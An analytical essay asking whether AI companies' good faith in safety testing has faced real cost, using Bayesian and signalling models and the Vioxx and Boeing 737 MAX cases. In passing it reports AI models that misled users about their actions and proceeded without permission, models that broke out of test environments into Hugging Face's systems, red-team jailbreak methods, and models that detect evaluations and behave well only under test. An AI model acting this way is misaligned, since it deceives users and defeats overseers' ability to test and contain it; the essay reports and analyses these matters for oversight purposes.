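# Has AI companies' good faith in safety testing been tested under real pressure, and how could one tell in advance?

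## What counts as a costly safety test and as good faith?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their own models for danger. A model is the trained program behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. In a safety test, a developer evaluates what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, to inform a decision about training or release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, have each published a policy on how they will respond to bad results. Most of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Business Standard reported, and outside testers see an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The public therefore relies heavily on the developers' good faith. Whether that reliance is justified depends on what developers do when an honest response to a test would harm their own interests.

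### From a test result to a decision

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get it to succeed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

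A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards harm. OpenAI's next release candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than its predecessor on such tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

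A safeguard test targets the protection around the model. The usual form is red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's refusals with role-play, misleading instructions or rewordings of the same question. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer form, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of the sealed computing environments where they are trained and reach the live internet.

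These results can decide something only once someone compares them with a standard. Developers set that standard in a safety framework, a published policy saying which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. The level at which the framework requires action is called a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds: a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level could open new ones. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy such models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, so the company was required to build stronger safeguards for it.

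Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by the AI systems themselves, and for automating research. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment, and then inform the board.

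The public learns of the results mainly through the system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests, published at release. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Tests can inform decisions about training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), though it conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

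### Where a company has room to bend

Developers make a series of judgement calls between choosing a safety test and acting on its result, and they can make each one in whichever way is convenient without writing anything false. Lying about the result is a cruder way to get round a test, and probably the rarest.

A company first has to choose what to test. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its framework, through its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning. Anthropic's tests for automated research cover only AI research for now, partly because progress there is easier to assess than in energy or weapons. There are respectable reasons for both choices, but a company in bad faith could give the same reasons, and a sincere one can start to treat the risks it knows how to measure as the only risks. The format of a test matters too. In a November 2026 paper summarised by Business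 Standard, Anthropic pointed out that a model which refuses every question about suicide will score well on refusals, though a person in distress needs a kind answer and a route to help. The same paper describes models that refuse a bad request at first and give in after several follow-up questions, so a developer that publishes only its single-question refusal rate is giving an accurate but misleading figure.

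Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools, train it further on the task or simply let it try again. Retries alone can change the result. If a model succeeds at a break-in with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, one attempt has a 5% chance of success, but a real attacker can make twenty, which raises the chance to 64%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on elicitation because it listed its methods without showing that they matched the effort an attacker would make. A team can also easily bias the result without intending to, if it keeps improving its set-up while a model does badly at coding but stops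 as soon as the model does badly at hacking. Outside testers may have to stop early. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

Anthropic will count its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. A model that could do nine-tenths of the staff's work would not meet the first test, and the second is open to dispute. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two updated ones, for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework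 now that models were approaching or reaching the critical levels in it. There is a decent case for revising a threshold when a model gets close to it, since that is when people learn most about it. But that is also when a company gains most by changing the threshold, and an outsider reading the new text will struggle to tell which motive was at work.

Results are often ambiguous. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Two weeks and several evaluations later, the company concluded that it did. A company that wanted to avoid disruption could accurately have called the same early evidence inconclusive. The outcome in such a case depends on whether doubt counts as a pass or a fail, and frameworks seldom specify which. Good results can be ambiguous as well.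 Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated, so they may behave well only in tests. Anthropic concedes in its Risk Report that this awareness may be more common than it believes. Developers also use AI models to grade the answers, and these models may pass a harmful answer because it contains a warning.

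A company must also decide whom to tell about its results. Anthropic allows itself to redact Risk Reports for legal, commercial, privacy and safety reasons, but it discloses that each redaction exists and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. It requires outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions are significant. Its own executives, board and oversight trust judge whether they are significant. The trust can also request an outside review of any report, though Anthropic may keep that review private. Bad faith at this stage mostly takes the form of omission. For instance, a system card can give a model's results with safeguards switched on and leave out the results without them.

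Last, the company decides whether to act. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that, because the text is so flexible and can be changed at any time, "the central principle is trust." Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes much the same complaint about OpenAI's 2025 version, which contains little about the tests themselves or the level of assurance they must give. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic tells investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. An executive who wants to launch will tend to ask whether the evidence permits it, rather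 than whether the evidence supports it, as they might if they had nothing at stake.

### What makes a result costly

A test result is costly if acting on it would lose the company money, time, market position or reputation. The sums are now very large. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). An unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion, though the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months.

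A company that delays a launch loses only part of that, because its older models keep selling. It loses the extra revenue the new model would have brought, and perhaps customers who leave for a rival's better model. Losing those customers may be the larger loss. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models.

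In the same filing, Anthropic warns that a training run can take weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail. That money should not affect the decision to launch, because it is already spent either way. In practice, it is hard to tell people that nobody will use a model they spent half a year on. Safety also has running costs. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

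Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The market valued the company at $2 trillion that day and at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors who pay such prices expect a great deal of growth, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, while most of its revenue varies with customers' use. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93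 pages of risks*, that the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic's directors have some legal cover for a costly delay. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated public purpose. Stockholders disappointed by a delay can still sell their shares.

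### Good faith, and when an event tests it

Good faith is the disposition to look for bad results, report them truthfully and act on them by the standard stated beforehand, even at a loss. Sincerity alone is not enough. An executive who sincerely believes a model is safe is not acting in good faith if he has arranged matters so that no contrary evidence could reach him, because he has avoided looking for bad results.

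Good faith also differs from competence. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in is strong evidence about how well OpenAI contained its models, but much weaker evidence about whether it wanted to find bad results and act on them. Outcomes are also a poor guide to good faith, because a company can ignore a failed test and, by luck, harm nobody. A company that holds a model back for six weeks over a failed test has acted in good faith even if the result proves to be a false alarm and the delay only loses it money.

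Nobody can inspect a company's good faith directly, so the evidence has to come from occasions when a company without it would probably have acted differently. Such an occasion is a test under pressure, and it meets four conditions.

1. The company stated a standard beforehand. Otherwise it can fit the standard to the result.
2. A result failed that standard. A company that passes its own tests has had nothing to give up.
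3. Acting on the result carried a material net cost, after subtracting whatever the company gained by acting or would have lost anyway.
4. The company had a real option to do otherwise. If a law forbade the launch or the product did not work, holding it back tells an observer little.

A case that meets all four criteria counts for more when outsiders can verify it. Outsiders mostly depend on the company's own account, and even specialist testers have reason to be polite. Chan told Axios that companies give testers access to private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

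Lark is an invented company. In January it publishes a rule: if a model completes 20% or more of 50 simulated break-ins without human help, Lark will not sell it until hired attackers have tried for two weeks to get past its safeguards and failed. In June, nine days before a launch, the new model completes 9 of the 50, or 18%. An engineer then allows it a second attempt at each task, and it completes 14, or 28%. Strengthening the safeguards and running the two-week trial would take six weeks. Lark's finance team expects to lose $40 million in sales for each week of delay, or $240 million in all, and to save $50 million in fraud and clean-up because of the better safeguards. The expected net cost of waiting is therefore $190 million. A rival will launch in three weeks.

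Lark could go ahead without lying. The system card would give the 18% and might mention the second run as exploratory work. The staff who wrote it might well believe it, although 9 successes in 50 trials are not enough to show that the model is below the threshold, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 31%.

Suppose Lark waits when a result has failed, the cost is material and only its own rule prevents the launch. The first condition is the weakest, because Lark fixed the number in January but left the number of attempts open. That makes the case slightly weaker evidence of good faith, although Lark did interpret the gap in its rule against its own interest. Now suppose a fire at a data centre would have delayed the launch by five weeks anyway. Waiting then costs one extra week of sales, $40 million, and saves $50 million. Lark could make exactly the same announcement,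 but it would be evidence of almost nothing. An outsider would need both the launch schedule and the test results to tell the two cases apart.

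## Why are untested good intentions weak evidence?

AI companies publish safety frameworks, sign joint statements and fund safety research, usually without giving up much to do so. This record is weak evidence of how they will act when safety does require a sacrifice, because a company without good faith would often have done the same things.

### How far a passed test should move an observer

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In its simplest version, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

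The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are two kinds of company. A committed company has good faith, and an opportunistic one behaves well only when that is in its interest. A "test" is an occasion on which a company can behave well or badly, not an evaluation of a model. The observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company is committed, or odds of 1 to 1.

In this example, a company starts with a 50% probability of being committed to safety rather than opportunistic, then passes an easy test, such as publishing a safety policy. If 95% of committed companies and 90% of opportunistic ones would pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability of commitment rises to 51%. Ten independent passes raise it to 63%. For a harder test, such as holding back a finished model, 80% of committed companies and 20% of opportunistic ones might pass.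 A single pass would then raise the probability from 50% to 80%, the same increase as 26 independent passes of easy tests.

| Evidence | Committed companies that pass | Opportunistic companies that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of commitment after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap test | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Ten cheap tests | 60% | 35% | 1.72 | 63% |
| One costly test | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
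| One costly test that observers reward | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |

The last row assumes that customers, investors or governments start to reward companies for holding back. More opportunists then have a reason to do so, and if 60% of them pass, the same delay raises the probability only to 57%. Such rewards may already exist, since Anthropic's share price rose after a delay.

The figure for ten easy tests is too high because it assumes that the passes are independent. Ten statements from the same communications department are closer to one test than to ten. If every company that passes the first test would also pass the other nine, the probability stays at 51%.

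Easy tests are of some use for spotting bad companies but nearly useless for identifying good ones, because failing is more informative than passing. Only 5% of committed companies fail an easy test, against 10% of opportunistic ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a company is committed from 50% to 33%. A pass does little to settle arguments. Someone who starts at 80% ends at 81%, and someone who starts at 20% ends at 21%, so an admirer and a critic can look at the same record and both feel confirmed.

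Nobody knows the real pass rates for AI companies, and there are too few leading developers to estimate them well. But the example shows that an observer should try to estimate the share of opportunists who would have passed.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) describes a situation in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver chooses an action after hearing the sender's message. How well each of them does depends on the facts and the action, but not on the message itself. A developer's announcement that it takes safety seriously comes close to this.

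Cheap talk can still carry some information if the two sides want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the better-informed side will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that its report can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Suppose a regulator wants to match its restrictions to a model's danger, both measured from 0 to 1, and initially considers every level of danger equally likely. The developer knows the danger and always wants restrictions 0.1 lighter than the regulator does. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate the danger, and the regulator would learn to ignore the figures. The regulator can still believe two vaguer messages. The developer reports "low" if the danger is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above, and the regulator responds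 with the average of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the developer wants restrictions of 0.6, midway between the two responses, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of the line. The reassuring message therefore covers 70% of the scale. If the developer wanted restrictions lighter by 0.25 or more, the regulator could learn nothing from any message.

System cards have some credibility because a developer that publishes a false figure may face lawsuits or angry customers. But a developer can still report selectively without lying.

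An act can be more informative than talk if it is harder for the wrong kind of company to imitate. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic model. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. In the paper's example, Group I workers are worth 1 to an employer and Group II workers are worth 2. Both can get an education, which does not make them more productive. An amount *y* of education costs Group I workers *y* and Group II workers *y*/2, in money and effort. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. If *y*\* is 1.5, a Group I worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he would earn without it. A Group II worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only Group II workers get educated, so employers can tell the two groups apart. This works for any *y*\* between 1 and 2. Below 1, everyone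 gets educated and employers learn nothing.

Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs the better type less. If it costs both types the same, both will send it or neither will, however high the cost. A six-week delay loses a committed AI company and an opportunistic one the same sales, so it distinguishes them only if the committed company loses less overall, for example because it also cares about the harm it avoids. So a large sacrifice is not by itself proof of sincerity, though people tend to treat it that way. A larger reward can also lead the worse type to send the signal. If Spence's employers paid educated workers 3 instead of 2, a Group I worker would get the education and end up with 1.5. This is why the rewarded test in the table is so much weaker.

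CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it backed down. A promise can meet that definition before anyone has had to keep it, provided some mechanism would penalize the sender for breaking it, but without such a mechanism it is still close to cheap talk.

### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

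An opportunistic company can choose when to fail, but the Bayesian example treats its pass rate as fixed. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone deciding whether to trust a partner with uncertain motives. The partner can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he benefits from building a reputation by being accurate and useful. An untrustworthy partner behaves well while the stakes are low, because trust is worth more to him than a small gain, but in some situations he benefits from betraying that trust when the stakes rise.

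Suppose an opportunistic developer thinks its reputation for safety is worth $500 million. It will pass tests when passing costs $5 million, $20 million or $60 million, and fail when passing costs $900 million. A committed developer would also pass the first three, so the likelihood ratio for each is about 1, and an observer who has seen those passes should be hardly any more confident about the fourth. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025), which combines a computational model with data from an online experiment, likewise describes senders who build trust through consistent honesty and can exploit it later.

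There is some evidence that real people become less cooperative as stakes rise. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants decide separately whether to split a jackpot or try to take it all. Contestants cooperated less when the jackpot was larger, in both absolute and relative terms. I would not lean on this too heavily if

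 the question were about companies alone, because contestants play once and have no reputation to protect afterwards, while a developer has to go on selling models.

*Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) models an agent who can quit at any time and whose reward for staying rises and falls with the stakes. In the model, a weak agent is tempted to leave when the stakes fall, and his behaviour depends only on the current stakes and their lowest level so far. This suggests that observers should look for the hardest moment a company has come through rather than count the easy ones. Passing a test that cost $20 million would be weak evidence that a company as large as Anthropic would pass one that cost $5 billion.

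In Sobel's model, an opportunist who expects to need people's trust for decades may behave well for that long, and the public is as safe in the meantime as if he were sincere. But this protection lasts only while his reputation is worth more to him than betrayal. A company that believes it is close to winning a race may not expect to need its reputation for long.

### How a sincere promise loses its appeal

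A company can also break a promise it fully meant to keep. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes this problem, now usually called time inconsistency, in which the best plan today includes a step that will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to take it. In the paper's example, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. People would live elsewhere if they believed this, but they know that once the houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

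Kydland and Prescott showed that a government can fail to keep a promise even when it wants what is best for society and takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, remarks that this is more surprising than people complaining about a greedy despot. The government fails because, by the time it has to act, the promise has already had whatever effect it was going to have on other people's decisions.

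Lark, the invented company from the previous section, is in a similar position. In January it promises to hold back any model that fails its test. Suppose the promise helps it win $300 million in contracts with hospitals, and keeping it might cost $190 million in June. The promise is then worth making, and Lark's executives may sincerely intend to keep it. By June the hospitals have signed. If they cannot cancel, Lark keeps the $300 million either way and only has to decide whether to give up $190 million. Protecting its reputation is a reason to do so, but winning the contracts, which persuaded Lark in January, no longer is.

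A developer that cared only about public safety could face the same problem. It might promise to pause to persuade a rival to slow down, and then, once the rival had done so, conclude that the world would be safer if the more careful company took the lead. Sincere companies also suffer if others expect such a reversal. Hospitals that expect Lark to change its mind will not pay for its promise in January, even if Lark would have kept it.

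### What sincerity leaves unsettled

Under the invented figures above, even a company known for certain to be committed would fail one in five tests that required a sacrifice. Time inconsistency is one reason, and there are at least three others.

People tend to read ambiguous results in the way that suits them. Suppose a test correctly fails a dangerous model 80% of the time. The team accepts any pass, but blames a failure on the set-up and reruns the test up to twice more. If the runs are independent, the dangerous model gets through 49% of the time instead of 20%. This can happen even when everyone involved is sincere and each rerun has a plausible technical reason.

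The people who made the promise may also no longer be in charge when it has to be kept. Sarita Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that a statement of ethical principles can be honest about what its writers intend and still be useless for predicting what their company will do. The writers can leave, or their superiors can overrule them. Staff who leave over a broken promise are likely to be those who cared about it most, so each departure makes the next breach easier. Owners change too, and Anthropic's stockholders now include people who had no part in its earlier promises. Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, observes that outsiders may reasonably doubt both whether developers' claims are true and whether they will stay true.

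The third reason concerns less careful competitors. A company's executives may think that if they hold a model back, a competitor will release something just as dangerous, so the delay will protect nobody and will give influence to people who deserve it less. Competition does create this pressure. Rosenstock cites a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, which argued that if responsible development costs more, even developers who want good outcomes face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting corners whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody did. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more recent economic model of firms racing to develop AI.

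The argument is sometimes correct, since a week's delay may achieve very little if a rival really will release an equally dangerous model next week. But it depends on claims about the rival's plans and safeguards that the company usually cannot check and has a strong motive to believe. Every developer can make the same argument about every other. It also leaves out the possibility that a delay would make it easier for the rival to delay too.

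The argument also makes companies harder to judge. Suppose enough committed companies accept it that only 50% of them pass the costly test, instead of 80%, while opportunists still pass 20% of the time. A pass now raises the probability of commitment to 71% rather than 80%, and a failure lowers it to 38% rather than 20%. An observer who sees a company go ahead can be less sure that it acted in bad faith. But the public is worse off, because even a company known to be committed now has only a 50% chance of holding back.

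### Rosenstock's doubt about commitments

Rosenstock doubts that looking for ways to make companies' commitments more credible is the right place to start. She borrows from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones get copied. She treats anything observable that carries information about a company as a signal, including what it publishes, what it leaves out, and what it does in the ordinary course of business. What a signal means depends on which companies send it and why. If good and bad companies all publish ethical principles, then publishing them isn't evidence that a company is good, whatever the principles say.

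Rosenstock writes that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected," so observers should look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, and a slow gazelle cannot easily do the same. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can evolve the same colours, and the more of them do, the less reliable the warning becomes. Rosenstock argues that requiring senders to sacrifice something has much the same effect as making a signal hard to fake. In earlier work with Cailin O'Connor, she modelled players who can apologise after cheating. They found that cooperation could evolve despite insincere apologies if apologising required a sacrifice or was hard to fake, provided the same players met often enough.

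Rosenstock sees two weaknesses in commitments. First, every company wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it, so observers end up trying to design rewards and penalties that make companies follow through. Second, AI development is so complex that it can be hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. For example, Anthropic requires a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, but reasonable people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Rosenstock would rather look for trustworthiness in general. Following the philosopher Karen Jones, she asks whether a company is competent, whether it recognises that others are relying on it, and whether it treats their reliance as a compelling reason to act as they expect.

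The second weakness seems to me

 

the more serious, because no penalty for breaking a promise can work if nobody can agree that a company has broken it. But her alternative has problems of its own. She warns that people erode a signal once they reward it, and cites the story of British colonial officials who paid a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. The same could happen to any informal sign of trustworthiness that investors or regulators began to favour. Her paper also offers a way of thinking about signals rather than data on which of them predict developers' behaviour. And commitments do one thing that general signs of character cannot: they fix a standard before the result is known. An observer can use both, and has good reason to, since a company will find it harder to fake several different signals than one.

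### The case for taking intentions seriously

An observer can learn something before a crisis, because people's dispositions show to some extent. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, raters guessed whether strangers would share a pot of money or try to take it all. They spent three or four seconds on each player, had no direct evidence of past behaviour at first, and were right more often than not. Companies provide far more evidence than a stranger's face does, including years of decisions about whom to hire and what to build.

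Suppose that 70% of committed companies and 35% of opportunistic ones would give their safety staff the power to stop a launch before any crisis. (These numbers are invented too.) Seeing a company do so raises the probability that it is committed from 50% to 67%, a larger increase than ten passes in low-stakes tests produce. Rosenstock's framework leaves room for such evidence, since a company also sends signals during ordinary business.

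Early preparation can reveal a company's intentions and also make them cheaper to act on. If Lark had strengthened its safeguards in the spring, only the two-week trial would remain. It would lose $80 million in sales and save $50 million in fraud and clean-up, for a net cost of $30 million instead of $190 million. Spence's model requires this difference in costs. A company that means to act on bad results has a reason to prepare for them, and preparation makes it easier to act even if its executives waver or their successors care less.

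A company's safety efforts are evidence of good faith only to the extent that an opportunist would not have made them. Safety researchers are often good engineers who improve the product, and better monitoring protects the company from lawsuits as well as the public from harm. An opportunist could have paid for both without any intention of holding back a model. Giving safety staff powers that inconvenience the business, such as access to results that executives would rather keep quiet, is stronger evidence. But executives can take those powers back. Also, the raters in the guessing game understood the stakes the strangers were playing for, whereas nobody knows in advance how much a developer will stand to lose from its next bad result.

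Preparation also helps only with problems the company foresaw. If Lark spends the spring strengthening its safeguards against hackers and the model then fails a test of whether it deceives users, Lark may still face a long delay. An observer will have learned little from its preparations about whether Lark will accept that delay.

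## How have companies in other industries handled bad safety results?

Courts and public inquiries have made drug companies and aircraft manufacturers hand over internal emails and test records, so outsiders can trace how those companies handled a bad result. They can seldom do this with AI developers. In the best-documented cases, people sometimes lied outright, but more often somebody found a harmless explanation for the result, or the people who understood it never told the people who could act on it.

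### Vioxx

The American drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can damage the stomach, and Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was gentler. In its VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious damage to the stomach and gut, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, as Bombardier and colleagues reported in *Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2000).

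VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether the difference in heart attack rates arose because Vioxx caused heart attacks or because naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The paper favoured the second explanation and presented the finding as a lower rate on naproxen.

*A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* puts the difference in heart attacks at fivefold, so naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for all of it. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the observational studies and found that naproxen appeared to prevent about 14%, which would produce only a 1.2-fold difference. It also pooled the randomised trials and found that, by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx were already having heart attacks at 2.3 times the rate of other patients (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Merck did not have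 that analysis in 2000, and the theory that naproxen protected against heart attacks was not absurd, but the company had a strong reason to test the theory before relying on it. Instead, according to *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021), in the year from August 2000 it ran an aggressive marketing campaign and asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis as well.

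The published figures were also incomplete. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, warned readers of the journal they edited that the VIGOR data were inaccurate. Three heart attacks were missing, all among patients on Vioxx. They happened after Merck had stopped counting heart problems, which it did about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. Each cut-off date might be defensible alone, but together they gave the drug's benefits longer to show up than its harms.

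Clear evidence that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and stroke came "only by happenstance", Topol (2004) wrote in *Failing the Public Health*. Merck was running a trial called APPROVe to test whether the drug could prevent colon polyps, and the 2,586 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo. Of those on Vioxx, 3.5% had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. Because a placebo doesn't protect the heart, Merck could no longer explain the difference by saying that the comparison drug had protected patients. The trial's safety monitoring board, which reviewed results as they came in, recommended stopping, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). The drug had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003.

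Merck deserves some credit for the withdrawal. It could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a stronger warning, since an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 the following February that the drug could be sold. Pfizer kept selling its rival drug Celebrex after stopping a similar trial in December 2004 that also showed more heart problems, although the overall evidence against Celebrex was more mixed. But the withdrawal cost Merck less than the sales it lost, because each further prescription would have exposed it to more lawsuits. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims it already faced.

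### The slow pilot in Boeing's simulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The fullest account of what Boeing knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is prosecutorial, but it quotes at length from Boeing's records.

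In 2012, Boeing had two test pilots deal with an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. One of them, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds, the time that Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allows for a similar fault. The other took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA uses that word for a failure likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. An engineer emailed the pilots to ask whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise it quickly enough.

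Boeing rated a fault in MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". Its staff recorded a test pilot's slow reaction to the fault in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, in almost the same words each time. The lower rating depended on pilots being trained to recognise the fault. Yet in March 2016, hours after managers approved a version of MCAS that could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

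Boeing's defence was that pilots already knew how to handle a runaway stabiliser, the fault that an MCAS failure was supposed to resemble. That belief was reasonable and easy to check. One pilot's slow response was thin evidence, so the natural next step was to test more pilots with all the alarms that a broken sensor would set off. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's simulator tests never examined how those alarms together would affect pilots' reactions. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes that the company changed neither the design nor the training. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about reaction times were wrong.

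At least four of the people who prepared, approved or received the six documents were Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the agency about the result. No rule required Boeing to disclose it. In a company survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they felt undue pressure. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat had already measured a similar conflict of interest. Within Boeing, Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing about the ten-second reaction or that the software relied on a single sensor.

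Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and in 2013 its staff had decided not to present MCAS as a new function because that could mean higher costs, more scrutiny from the regulator and more pilot training. But the records do not show an executive reading the simulator result and choosing to hide it. Teal may have been entirely sincere, but that did not protect anyone, because a bad result at Boeing could appear in six documents without reaching the person who signed off the design.

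### Results that nobody had to publish

Vioxx and the 737 MAX are single cases, but *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) covers a whole set of trials. Companies had registered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the FDA, which kept its own reviews of them. The researchers looked for each trial in the medical journals and compared any published account with the FDA's review. The trials tested whether the drugs worked rather than whether they were safe, but a failed trial was just as unwelcome to the company that made the drug.

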